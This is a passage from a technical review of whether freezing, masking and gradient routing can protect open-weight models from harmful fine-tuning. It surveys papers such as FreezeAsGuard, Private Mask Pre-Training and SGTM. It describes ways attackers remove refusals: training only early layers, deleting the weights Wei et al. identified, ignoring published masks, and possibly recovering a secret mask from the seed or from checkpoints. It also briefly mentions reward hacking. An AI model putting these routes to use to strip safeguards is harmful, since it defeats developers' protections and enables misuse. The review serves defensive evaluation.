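| Yi-1.5-9B | 1–6% | 6–11% | 39–64% | 29–59% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33–50% | 66–73% | 10–17% | 3–5% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 71–78% | 90–96% | 0–1% | 0% |

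OLMo-2-13B is the clearest exception to the general failure. With one writable layer, it kept nearly all its refusals and gave no unsafe answers on any of the three seeds. Qwen2.5-14B rarely refused, but Llama-Guard classified almost none of its answers as unsafe. Measured by unsafe answers instead of refusals, an attack limited to one writable layer achieved little on three of the six models. On Llama, about half the answers were still unsafe.

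There is no obvious rule for predicting which models will resist attack. OLMo-2-13B is not the largest of the six, and Tulu became much more harmful when the number of writable layers fell from two to one. A provider would have to test each model separately.

Which layers are writable also matters. When the researchers left the first two layers of OLMo-2-13B writable instead of the last two, the model refused only 1–3% of requests and 73–86% of its answers were unsafe. Attacks through the first four layers worked on every model. The models refused at most 32% of requests, and 50–95% of their answers were unsafe.

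This is a problem for methods that freeze only a band of middle layers, such as SPPFT. Any behaviour that training can produce by changing only the first four layers is still reachable when other layers are trainable as well. A mask that leaves the first four layers trainable therefore cannot make the harmful behaviour unreachable on these models, whichever other weights it freezes. Ordinary training might still fail to find weights that produce it, particularly with few harmful examples, which is consistent with the protection that freezing gave when there were few such examples.

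### Finding a behaviour and defending it

Researchers had already found a similar gap in knowledge editing, which changes a fact stored in a model without retraining the whole model. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the layer where a fact appears to be stored is the best place to change it. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and 652 facts stored in it.

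The researchers located a fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In a prompt such as "Paris is located in", they added random noise to the model's representation of "Paris" so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original state at a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. To change the fact, they used ROME, which edits one matrix in a chosen layer so that the model gives a new, false answer.

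The layer where tracing placed a fact barely predicted which layer was best to edit. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

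One reason for caution is that ROME's average success score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the researchers also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. Their explanation is that many layers could store a given fact and some happen to do so, but an edit to a different layer can override what those layers contribute.

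In the view of Hase and colleagues, causal tracing shows where the model carries information as it processes a prompt, which may not be the best place to intervene. The same distinction applies to refusal. Patching on Llama correctly identified a depth at which the original state restores refusals after an ordinary attack, but it did not show that an attack had to work by damaging the layers below that depth.

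Defending a behaviour is harder than editing a fact, because an editor needs only one layer that works, while a defender has to block every layer that training could use instead. Having more such layers makes editing easier but gives training more ways around the freeze.

Poor methods for locating knowledge might be a simpler explanation for these failures. This is hard to rule out in an ordinary model, because nobody knows for certain where it stores anything. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for methods that make models forget, points out that checking one location method against another is circular, since both could make the same mistake. It instead chooses where the material will be stored before the model learns it.

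*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) describes an experiment that added invented facts to Qwen2.5-7B through known sets of weights. Its location method then identified the right set in 17 of 18 pairs. But training an adapter removed facts better than training the model's own weights in 35 of 36 cases. The known storage location matched the better method in only 17 of those 36 cases, about what chance would give. In this small test, even an accurate location was therefore a poor guide to where to intervene.

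Different methods can also place refusal in different layers. Lee and colleagues compared the transition depth with the last layer at which the original model adds to its refusal direction, the direction in its activations that earlier work linked to refusing. That layer was above the transition depth in two of the four models and below it in the other two. A provider might therefore freeze quite different layers depending on which measurement it used to choose the mask.

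Even if a mask covers the right weights at first, harmless fine-tuning may change which weights matter. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and tracked which components the models used for various tasks. They identified these components by disturbing the connections between weight matrices and measuring how the output changed. Other components often replaced the important ones, even on a task where the model already scored above 85% before training. The attention parts of the layers changed much more than the feed-forward parts. The tasks were ones such as arithmetic and judging the sentiment of a sentence, so it is unclear whether the components used for refusal would change as readily without an attack. If they do, a mask chosen before training could end up protecting weights that the model no longer relies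 on to refuse.

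## What can an attacker who holds the weights do about the mask?

An attacker who has downloaded a model can train it without the mask, because the weights file contains no mask and whoever runs the training decides which values may change. The ten-example attack by Qi and colleagues on Llama-2-7b-Chat would work unchanged on a model whose developer had recommended freezing weights.

The attacker has other options too, and they matter for proposals that try to make a freeze harder to ignore.

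| Option | What the attacker needs besides the weights | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore or edit the mask | A training program and some harmful examples | The same as fine-tuning without a mask |
| Change frozen values without training | A way to find the values that matter | Minutes on one graphics card for a model with 7 billion weights |
| Reset the frozen weights and retrain | Data to restore whatever else those weights did | From very little to a large share of the original training |
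| Add new trainable parts, such as an adapter | A training program and some harmful examples | Usually less than full fine-tuning |

### Changing frozen values without training

A gradient mask acts only on the updates made during training, so it can't stop someone from editing the values in the file. Wei and colleagues found that a small edit can be enough to make a model less safe. In Llama-2-7B-chat, they zeroed the weights that scored high for safety but not for general ability, the set difference described earlier. Then they measured how often the model answered harmful requests and how well it did on six standard question-answering tests.

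| What the researchers removed | Attack success | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 58% |
| 0.63% of the weights | 10% | 54% |
| 2.41% of the weights | 92% | 51% |
| 6 of 4,096 directions in each matrix | 71% | 58% |

Finding and removing the weights typically took 12 minutes on one A100 graphics card. The 10% figure understates the damage from even the smallest edit. When the researchers removed the system prompt and sampled five answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 86% of the requests.

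The model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing when its accuracy fell from 58% to 51%. Guessing would score about 37.5%, because three of the six tests offer two possible answers and the other three offer four. Removing directions instead of single weights avoided this loss but also removed fewer refusals.

When Wei and colleagues instead removed the weights with the highest safety scores, without first setting aside those that general ability also needs, the model lost its refusals but its accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. Removing only the most safety-relevant direction from each matrix lowered accuracy to 38%, so either method leaves an attacker with a model of little use.

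An attacker could use a published mask over safety weights to find which weights to remove. This would save little work, since finding them takes minutes anyway. The mask could also mislead the attacker, because if it freezes the top safety weights, including those the model also needs for other tasks, removing all of them ruins the model.

*Gradient Immunity*, which proposes protecting a small safety-critical part of an otherwise open model, excludes from its threat model attackers who delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain that part. It assumes that these attacks require much greater resources than ordinary fine-tuning. Given these results, that assumption is false if the part is merely frozen, because ignoring the freeze requires no extra resources and deleting the weights can require fewer than a training run. The assumption may still hold if the part is instead hardened by encryption.

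### Resetting the frozen weights and retraining

An attacker could also replace the frozen values with random numbers or zeros and then train the model to work again. This destroys everything those weights encoded, so how much capability the attacker has to restore depends on what else the weights did.

If the frozen weights served almost nothing but refusal, an attacker who deleted them would need little retraining. The 2.41% of weights deleted in the experiment by Wei and colleagues come close to this case. Deleting them removed most refusals and left a working model, so the attacker would hardly need to retrain it. If the frozen weights also carry general ability, the attacker has to rebuild that ability, which takes far more data and computing time than teaching a model to stop refusing. This is also true of masks that cover a large part of the network. Deleting a random 10% of the weights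 pushed Llama-2-7B-chat's accuracy below 50%, and SPPFT freezes nine of that model's 32 layers.

The harder case is difficult to quantify because there seems to be no published test of this attack on a frozen language model. Mallya and Lazebnik's PackNet paper gives a hint from image classifiers. They zeroed half of a network's weights and recovered nearly all of its accuracy by retraining the rest, but they had chosen the weights closest to zero, which the network could most easily do without.

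Wei and colleagues suggest that making safety regions hard to isolate could lead to safer models. When safety weights also support useful abilities, deleting or resetting them does more damage to those abilities. This overlap does little against an attacker who unfreezes the weights and trains them from their current values, because that training starts with the model's general ability intact and only has to change the refusals. For a plain mask, resetting is therefore the attacker's worst option.

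Resetting makes more sense if the developer has chosen released values that are hard to train. *IMMA* (2023), a method for image generators, searches for weights from which fine-tuning on a forbidden subject goes badly. Researchers call such methods model immunization. The obstacle is then in the file itself, so an attacker can't remove it by ignoring an instruction.

Even so, the attacker may not need to destroy anything, as the two-weight network from earlier, with output b · a · x, shows. With a frozen at 2, each training step removed 20% of the remaining error. If the attacker doubles a and halves b, the output stays the same, so nobody could tell the two networks apart by using them. But the size of each correction is proportional to the square of a, so each step now removes 80% of the remaining error.

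In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested rewrites of this kind on real models, along with changes to the attacker's data and learning rate. They tried four immunization methods, including IMMA, on image generation and image classification. Protection weakened substantially when the attacker used a different training set-up from the one the defender had assumed, and in many cases the immunized model relearned the forbidden ability nearly as well as an unprotected one. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason to expect this. Rewriting a model without changing the function it computes preserves the information in it but can change how fast it trains. They construct a case in which the model contains no harmful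 information by two different measures but still recovers the harmful ability in one gradient step.

### How FreezeAsGuard learns its mask

FreezeAsGuard, by Huang and colleagues, is the most developed attempt to use a mask on models that anyone can download. It concerns Stable Diffusion, a family of open diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise step by step, guided by a text description. People fine-tune these models on a few hundred pictures to add a new subject or style, and some use this to forge portraits of public figures, copy living artists or make explicit images. The publisher wants a mask that makes fine-tuning work badly for such subjects but normally for permitted ones, such as the user's own portraits.

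Scoring each tensor separately would miss how tensors make up for one another during training, so Huang and colleagues learn the whole mask at once. They use two nested optimisation problems. The inner one simulates a user who fine-tunes the writable tensors on both kinds of image. The outer one adjusts the mask so that the simulated user does badly on the targeted images and well on the permitted ones. With 1 for a trainable tensor, the partly frozen model is

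$$\theta(m) = (1-m)\odot\theta_{\text{pre}} + m\odot\theta_{\text{ft}}$$

where θ_pre holds the original values and θ_ft the fine-tuned ones. The outer problem is to find the mask that minimises

$$-\lambda_1 L_{\text{targeted}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{permitted}} + \kappa\,(f-\rho)^2$$

The two losses measure the simulated user's remaining error on each kind of image, and λ₁ and λ₂ balance them. The last term pulls f, the share of tensors frozen, toward ρ, the share the publisher picks, and κ sets how strongly it pulls.

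Gradient descent can't adjust a mask that jumps between 0 and 1, so each entry can take any value from 0 to 1 during learning, and the software rounds it at the end. The procedure starts from a fully fine-tuned model with almost nothing frozen. For each tensor, it estimates how the losses would change if the values moved back towards the originals. Suppose fine-tuning raised a weight from 1.0 to 1.4, and near its present value each unit of increase lowers the targeted loss by 2 and the permitted loss by 0.5. Moving the weight back by 0.4 would raise the targeted loss by about 0.8 and the permitted loss by about 0.2. With λ₁ and λ₂ both at 1, the sum of the first two terms falls by about 0.6, so the procedure moves the mask towards freezing this weight's tensor.

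In principle, the simulated user should train to the end after every change to the mask, but that would take a lot of compute. Huang and colleagues noticed that the loss drops quickly in the first five to ten steps and then fluctuates, so they run only ten steps between changes.

### Results on portraits

For the main experiment, the researchers collected 8,703 web photographs of 25 public figures and picked ten people as targeted and ten as permitted. They learned the mask on some of the photographs and acted as the attacker by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion v1.5 on others for 2,000 steps. A face-recognition model then measured the distance between real and generated faces, where a larger distance means less resemblance. Sixteen students also rated, from 1 to 7, how likely each image was to show the same person as a real photograph.

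| Protection | Face distance, targeted | Face distance, permitted | Human score, targeted | Human score, permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full fine-tuning) | 0.436 | 0.436 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Unlearning (UCE) | 0.445 | 0.442 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| IMMA | 0.467 | 0.462 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Learned mask, 30% frozen | 0.482 | 0.449 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Random mask, 30% frozen | 0.429 | 0.429 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Learned mask, 50% frozen | 0.530 | 0.499 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
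| Random mask, 50% frozen | 0.513 | 0.512 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

UCE edits a model's weights so that the model no longer associates a name with a particular face. The figures for full fine-tuning are identical for the two groups on every measure, so they may be averages over all twenty people.

The mask affects the result as long as the user keeps it on. With 30% of the tensors frozen, the human score for targeted people fell from 6.7 to 3.6, while permitted people still scored 6.0. A random mask that froze the same share of tensors lowered the human score only to 5.9 and did not increase the face distance, so the choice of tensors matters.

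The mask's effect was much smaller when measured with the face-recognition model than when judged by the students. Before any fine-tuning, the distance was 0.96. Full fine-tuning reduced it by 0.524 and fine-tuning with the 30% mask reduced it by 0.478, so a user who kept the mask still got 91% of the improvement in resemblance. Huang and colleagues report that the mask often produced stretched faces and similar artefacts, which may affect human judgments more than the face-recognition measure. Such flaws would make a forged portrait less convincing to people, but the face-recognition result fits poorly with the claim that the subjects are unrecognisable.

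The paper's headline figures also seem to come from different masks. Huang and colleagues report 37% stronger mitigation than competing methods, with less than 5% impact on permitted uses. The 37% matches the distances measured with a second face-recognition model when half of the tensors were frozen (0.638, compared with 0.464 for UCE). The 5% is their figure for the 30% mask. With half of the tensors frozen, the human score for permitted people dropped to 4.3, which would put off many honest users.

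The learned mask's advantage over a random one shrinks as the frozen share grows, because a large random mask is likely to cover the important tensors too. In the first version of the paper, from May 2024, Huang and colleagues measured general image quality rather than face recognition. The random mask hindered fine-tuning on targeted people nearly as well as the learned one at a frozen share of 30%, and equally well at 40%, although the learned mask interfered less with fine-tuning on company logos.

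Other subjects needed larger masks. To stop the model from copying one artist's style, the researchers froze 70% of the tensors, which cut the human score from 5.9 to 1.7, while a random mask cut it to 4.9. The score for the permitted artist also fell, from 5.4 to 3.8, compared with 4.2 for the random mask. For explicit images, full fine-tuning raised a nudity detector's score, and a 70% mask prevented about half of that increase.

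All these tests assume a user who keeps the mask and trains as the publisher expects. The simulated user and the test attacker used the same learning rate, 0.00001. Xu and Zhang's work on language models suggests that sparse masks tolerate, and sometimes need, much higher rates, so an attacker might do better under the same mask by raising the rate. Huang and colleagues did not test higher rates or adapters. In the first version of their paper, they note that most people who fine-tune these models use adapters or similar methods to save memory, but they left these methods out because full fine-tuning is harder to defend against.

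### The claim that the protection is irreversible

A user who holds the weights can fine-tune without the mask, or fine-tune with it and then continue without it. Both versions of the paper nevertheless describe the mitigation as "irreversible", because a freeze restricts fine-tuning itself. Other defences alter the training data or the weights, which users can undo by fine-tuning on their own pictures. The description is correct only for a training run that keeps the mask, where further training doesn't change the frozen tensors.

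According to the project's code page, Huang and colleagues store the learned mask in a separate folder from the model. The training script applies the mask only when the user selects the learned-mask option and gives the folder's location.

A user who leaves out the mask is doing full fine-tuning, which the FreezeAsGuard paper uses as its baseline. This produced portraits with a face distance of 0.436 and a human score of 6.7. UCE and IMMA, the two methods FreezeAsGuard is meant to outperform, work better against such a user because they change the values in the file. Under the same fine-tuning, UCE held the human score to 4.6 and IMMA to 5.1. A more determined attacker might defeat either method, as Li, Wang and colleagues found for IMMA, but would have to do more than fine-tune the model as usual.

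The first version relies on the publisher's own fine-tuning software to make users keep the mask, and the second relies on the publisher's instructions. Neither prevents a user from training without the mask in other software, and the paper mentions that many public tools can fine-tune these models.

The remaining argument is that an attacker might keep the mask because it saves memory and time. Freezing 30% of the tensors cut memory use from 18.28 to 14.15 GB and the time per batch from 1.17 to 1.02 seconds, so 2,000 batches would take 34 minutes instead of 39. Few people set on forging a portrait would accept a worse one to save five minutes. The memory saving is a stronger incentive, because a 16 GB graphics card could run the masked version but not the full one, though a 24 GB card could run either. But freezing other tensors would also save memory, so an attacker could freeze ones that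 matter less for the forgery, or train an adapter.

### What a deterrent of this kind is worth

Huang and colleagues anticipate the objection that users can drop the mask. They reply that most people who misuse these models are not professionals and follow the publisher's instructions. This is plausible, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports part of it, with the judgement that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove the safeguards of open-weight models. The report still describes highly motivated malicious actors as a concern. Huang and colleagues give no data on how many users follow such instructions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

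Amateurs also don't have to remove a safeguard themselves. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), people have already fine-tuned many open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards. Once somebody shares such a model, anyone can download it. Suppose 95% of would-be forgers keep the mask, and 50 of them independently want portraits of the same politician. The chance that all 50 keep it is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so there is about a 92% chance that at least one person has a model that produces good forgeries and can share it.

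The deterrent is therefore most useful when a tuned model is useful only to its maker. Forging portraits of a private person, such as a classmate or a former partner, is one such case, but FreezeAsGuard does not cover it. The publisher has to choose the targeted people in advance and have photographs of them. In one comparison of two 30% masks learned for different people, only 9% of the model's tensors were frozen in both, so a mask for one person gives limited protection to another. A private person's face would also look much like the user's own portraits, which the mask is designed to allow.

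A freeze can't stop a model from drawing faces it has already learned, such as those of well-known people. The code page includes an optional first step that erases the targeted people from the model before the mask is learned. An attacker could avoid both protections by starting from an older, already public copy of Stable Diffusion.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) distinguishes a safety regime, in which nobody is attacking, from a security regime, in which motivated attackers have varying skills and budgets. In the safety regime, making a model slower to train in unwanted ways can prevent accidental misuse and help a publisher show that it acted responsibly, so a recommended mask can be useful. In the security regime, the mask would stop only attackers who never try anything outside the instructions. The paper also states that no known method definitively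 prevents people from training open weights for harmful purposes.

No independent test of FreezeAsGuard seems to have appeared since 2024. *GIFT* (2025), a later defence for the same kind of image generator, changes the released weights, as IMMA does, and none of the four methods that Li, Wang and colleagues examined uses a mask. It would be useful for another laboratory to check the portrait results with adapters and higher learning rates. The defence depends even more on how many users voluntarily keep a recommended setting, and finding that out would require a survey.

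## Can a mask used before release protect a model afterwards?

FreezeAsGuard depends on users keeping a setting they are free to drop. A developer can avoid this problem by using a mask in its own training and releasing only the result, so that any protection is in the values of the weights. Researchers have tried this to make a model hard to fine-tune, to remove its knowledge of a topic, and to make its refusals harder to delete. An attacker can still train the released weights however they like, so these methods should be judged by how much work it takes to undo the protection.

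### Pre-training with a secret mask

Wang and colleagues want to publish a model that works well as released but improves little when others fine-tune it. Their method, Private Mask Pre-Training, applies a mask during pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

1. Train the model briefly as a warm-up. At each update, rank all the weights by the absolute size of their gradients and mark the top 70% as trainable. Keep the first mask that stays stable. The researchers allowed 500 updates and required an overlap of at least 99% between successive masks for five updates, which means that only about 0.5% of the selected weights changed each time.
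2. Return to the random starting values and pre-train on the full dataset, changing only the selected 70%. The other 30% keep their random values, although the model still uses them in every computation.
3. Publish all the weights and keep the mask private.

Anyone who fine-tunes the published model without the mask will also change the 30% of weights that pre-training left unchanged. The developer can give the mask to trusted users, who then train only the selected weights.

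Wang and colleagues explain why this should hinder fine-tuning with an argument about curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as a weight moves. For a small step of size η along a fine-tuning gradient g, the loss L on pre-training text becomes approximately

$$L(\theta-\eta g)\approx L(\theta)-\eta\,\nabla L\cdot g+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g^{\top}Hg$$

where ∇L is the slope of the pre-training loss and H is the matrix of its curvatures. Pre-training has brought the slope to zero for the trained weights. The researchers assume that the loss is nearly flat around those weights but curves steeply upwards when the frozen ones move, because training never adapted them. Suppose the curvature is 0.1 for a trained weight and 10 for a frozen one. Moving each by 0.1 adds 0.0005 to the loss for the trained weight and 0.05 for the frozen one, so a fine-tuning step that disturbs the frozen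 weights damages what the model has learned.

This leaves out the slope for the frozen weights, which pre-training could not bring to zero. If that slope is −1, moving the frozen weight up by 0.1 changes the loss by −0.1 + 0.05, which lowers it by 0.05. Moving the weight down by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.15. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this term "has no guaranteed sign", yet they conclude that a sufficiently small step raises the expected loss. That doesn't follow, because if the fine-tuning data were more pre-training text, g would on average equal ∇L, and a small enough step would lower the loss.

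The argument also defines the gain from fine-tuning as the improvement in pre-training loss, which is a poor measure of an attacker's success. An attacker wants the model to learn a new task and may not mind if it gets worse at others. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theory.

The researchers pre-trained two small models, with the designs of GPT-2 and TinyLlama, each with and without the method, then fine-tuned them on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The table gives accuracy for the TinyLlama design on three of these tasks: judging whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), whether a film review is positive (SST-2), and whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (MNLI). The last column compares how much fine-tuning improved accuracy with and without the secret mask.

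| Task | Before fine-tuning, ordinary | Before, secret mask | After full fine-tuning, ordinary | After, secret mask | Share of the improvement that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 50.58% | 50.72% | 79.37% | 63.75% | 45% |
| SST-2 | 50.69% | 50.80% | 83.14% | 76.03% | 78% |
| MNLI | 36.77% | 32.81% | 71.17% | 59.52% | 78% |

The method weakened fine-tuning but did not prevent it. Fine-tuning with adapters gave a similar result, with the protected model reaching 62.47% on QNLI and the ordinary model 78.73%. Training for more passes or at any of three common learning rates did not close the gap. A random mask of the same size left the model easier to fine-tune, so how the method selects weights seems to matter.

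Wang and colleagues also report that the method preserves the model's abilities before fine-tuning, but these tests can't show that. Guessing would score about 50% on QNLI and SST-2 and about 33% on MNLI, so neither version had much ability to lose. Under the stated settings (20,000 updates of 32 passages, each 256 tokens long), both were trained on 164 million tokens, or 0.15 per weight, while a common rule of thumb is 20 per weight. The researchers also used only one random seed, so the table doesn't show how much the results vary between runs.

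None of the fine-tuning data was harmful and the models had no safety training, so whether the method would make refusals harder to remove is unknown. The GLUE results give little reason to expect that it would, since the masked model still learned most of what the ordinary one did on two of the three tasks above, and as few as ten examples can be enough to remove refusals.

### Whether the mask can stay secret

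Wang and colleagues consider an attacker who can see gradients but does not know the mask, how many weights it covers, or how gradient sizes differ between trained and frozen weights. They plotted the gradients of both groups on one held-out input and found that the two distributions overlapped heavily. They conclude that such an attacker could not reliably tell which weights were frozen.

This is a weak attacker. The plot leaves out gradients close to zero, which according to its caption belong mostly to frozen weights, so a near-zero gradient may be a useful sign that a weight is frozen. The argument also relies on the attacker seeing only one or a few gradients, but someone who has downloaded the model can compute as many as they like, on any text, and average them.

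There may be easier ways to find the mask without using gradients. The attacks below are untested inferences from how the method works. They all rely on the frozen weights keeping their starting values.

- **Regenerating the starting values.** Training software produces random starting values from a seed, a number that makes the same sequence come out every time. An attacker who knew the seed and had the program could regenerate the values and look for exact matches in the published file. The seed in the published experiments was 42, a popular choice that an attacker might try first. If weight decay had shrunk the frozen weights, they would all be the same multiple of their starting values, which would be just as easy to spot.
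- **Comparing two saved copies.** If the developer published the model at two points in pre-training, the frozen weights would be identical in both, or differ only by that common multiple.
- **Getting the mask from a trusted user.** Every user who receives the mask can copy it, and the developer can't change the mask of a model that it has already released.

A developer could keep the seed secret and publish only the final weights. An attacker would then have only statistical clues about which weights were frozen, because a value such as 0.013 could belong to a frozen weight or a trained one.

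An attacker without the mask might also succeed by continuing to pre-train all the weights on ordinary text before fine-tuning. The slope of the loss for the frozen weights is probably not zero, so this training should lower the loss and gradually remove the mismatch that the method relies on. It is unclear how long this would take, and it could be expensive for a large model.

### Steering knowledge into weights that can be deleted

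A developer can also make the mask depend on the training text. In *gradient routing*, training on text about an unwanted topic updates only a designated part of the network, which the developer deletes after training. If the knowledge has collected there, the released model no longer has it. An attacker can't recover the deleted weights by unfreezing them, because the released file doesn't contain them.

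Filtering unwanted text out of the training data requires developers to label enormous amounts of text with imperfect classifiers, and a filter has no effect on anything it misses. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes that routing can still help with missed text, through an effect it calls absorption. Once labelled examples have built useful features in the designated part of the model, the model also uses those features on unlabelled text about the same topic. Its predictions on that text are already fairly good, so there is less error to drive learning elsewhere.

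They tested this on a model with 28 million weights, trained on simple children's stories. They treated stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, about 20% of the total, as unwanted. They added extra neurons to the model, directed the training updates from selected words in these stories to those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. Then they retrained the model on 64 of the unwanted stories to see how much of its ability to predict such stories returned.

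When some of the unwanted stories were unlabelled, routing removed more than filtering did. When every story was labelled, filtering resisted retraining best. After the researchers adjusted for the general damage routing did to the model, routing did only about as well as RMU, a method that fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal representations of a topic.

They also tried a larger model, with 700 million weights. They steered gradients from 20 words and word-pieces related to virology, such as "RNA" and "vaccine", into 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss on virology text by 1.69 and on ordinary web text by even more, 1.94. After 32 steps of repair on ordinary text and up to 20 steps of retraining on two virology documents, the virology loss was 0.18 above its original level and the ordinary loss was 0.03 above. Some of the removal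 was therefore specific to virology, but retraining on two documents is a very small attack.

### Selective Gradient Masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which masks the gradients of the weights themselves, as an ordinary freeze does. The original experiments masked the gradients of activations, the values that neurons produce. In the four-weight network from earlier, masking the gradient at the first neuron would stop a from changing, since a comes before the neuron. But c comes after it, and its gradient is the error times the neuron's value, so the unwanted text would still change c. Masking the gradient at a neuron also alters the gradients of all the weights further back.

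The developer designates a small part of each layer for the unwanted topic. In the larger experiment, this part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons. Training then treats each piece of text according to its label.

| Label | Designated weights in the forward pass | Weights that the text can change |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted topic | Used normally | Only the designated weights |
| None | Used normally | All |
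| Other topics | Set to zero | All except the designated weights |

The method in the last row trains the model to work without the designated weights, which the developer permanently sets to zero at the end. PackNet similarly masked both the gradient and the weights. Momentum is less of a problem here than in an ordinary freeze. It can still move the other weights slightly during a step on unwanted text, but only because of earlier text that was allowed to change them.

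**Removing Spanish.** Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove the Spanish. Because they knew the language of every story, they could hide some labels and measure the effect. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM removed nearly as much Spanish as a perfect filter would, but made the model slightly worse at English. The model's final English loss was about what a model trained on data from a 99% filter had reached 80% of the way through training.

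They also measured how much Spanish leaked into the weights they kept. When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the model saw 144 million Spanish tokens without any mask. Its final loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% as many. If a filter had missed the same stories, all 144 million tokens would have had their full effect on the model. Larger models leaked less over the range they tested, from 8 to 64 million weights. This is encouraging, but even the largest is far smaller than the models people use.

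Absorption seems to be the reason. When the researchers gave a trained model Spanish text with no mask applied, the gradients relative to the size of the weights were much larger in the designated part than in the rest.

**Removing biology.** For a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and used Wikipedia's topic classifier to label biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. The labels are imperfect because an article on medicine or chemistry can contain a lot of biology. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

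Losses are hard to interpret directly, so the table expresses each one in terms of computing effort. A figure of 5% means that an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 5% less training. A high figure for biology means the removal worked, but elsewhere it means the model lost knowledge the developer wanted to keep.

| Topic of the test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
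| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography and history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

SGTM removed slightly more biology than either filter. It kept much more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter but less than the weak one. The filters' figures in the last row are negative because the filtered models received the same total training on fewer subjects, so they learned more about culture, geography and history.

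The choice between filtering and SGTM depends on how accurate the labels are. In the Spanish experiment, filtering matched SGTM's removal only when the classifier caught every unwanted story. On Wikipedia, the weak filter removed most of the biology with little loss in other subjects, so a developer has to decide whether SGTM's extra removal is worth some loss of general knowledge.

### How long relearning takes

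An attacker can restore the removed knowledge by training the model on the topic again. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on an equal mixture of biology and other articles, and counted the steps until each model's biology loss matched that of a model trained on all of Wikipedia.

| How biology was removed | Steps to relearn | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 50 | 13 million |
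| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM therefore took seven times as many steps to undo as RMU, but about as many as ordinary filtering. The comparison with RMU is less impressive than it sounds, because RMU is easy to undo. Pre-training took 9,689 steps of roughly the same size, so the 350 steps needed to undo SGTM are 3.6% of the original training. By the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per weight per token, undoing SGTM would take about 37 minutes on an A100 graphics card running at 40% of its peak speed, and undoing RMU would take about five.

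The amount of text is a bigger obstacle. Judging by the batch size and the share of biology articles, the model trained on all of Wikipedia processed about 188 million biology tokens, so the attacker needed roughly half as much biology text as the original training. That is far more than the hundred examples Lee and colleagues used to remove refusals. Anyone can download Wikipedia, but text on a dangerous and specialised subject may be scarce.

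These figures might not carry over to large models. If relearning also took 3.6% of the effort for a model that cost $10 million to pre-train, it would cost about $360,000, which would deter many attackers but not a well-funded one. Larger models usually need fewer examples to learn something, so relearning might take a smaller share of the effort for them. An attacker might also want only a narrow part of the subject, such as one laboratory procedure, and stop long before recovering all of biology.

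SGTM's model had a slightly higher general loss than the filtered models, which might have slowed its relearning. To check this, the researchers repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at about the same general loss as SGTM's. SGTM then took about as long to undo as the weak filter. Its biology loss fell faster at first, which the researchers take as a sign that SGTM had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

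The SGTM paper describes its work as a proof of concept. The models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so all the evidence comes from losses on proxy topics. The paper also says that SGTM, like filtering, would probably fail against a user who puts the missing information in the prompt.

The model before deletion can also serve as a full version for vetted users. With the settings used for the main results, this version was only as good at biology as an ordinary model given 85% less training. Looser settings reduced that penalty to 30% and still gave a figure of 88% after deletion. A developer that kept the full version would have to protect it from theft.

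Later work has extended routing to larger models and other purposes. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) gives each restricted topic its own module, which the developer can switch on or off. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies routing after pre-training, to models with up to 32 billion weights. It targets reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in ways its developer did not intend. Ward, Hu and colleagues steer examples of reward hacking into an adapter and later remove it. On a model with 8 billion weights, this reduced reward hacking from as much as 38% of attempts to almost none.

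### Building spare safety pathways

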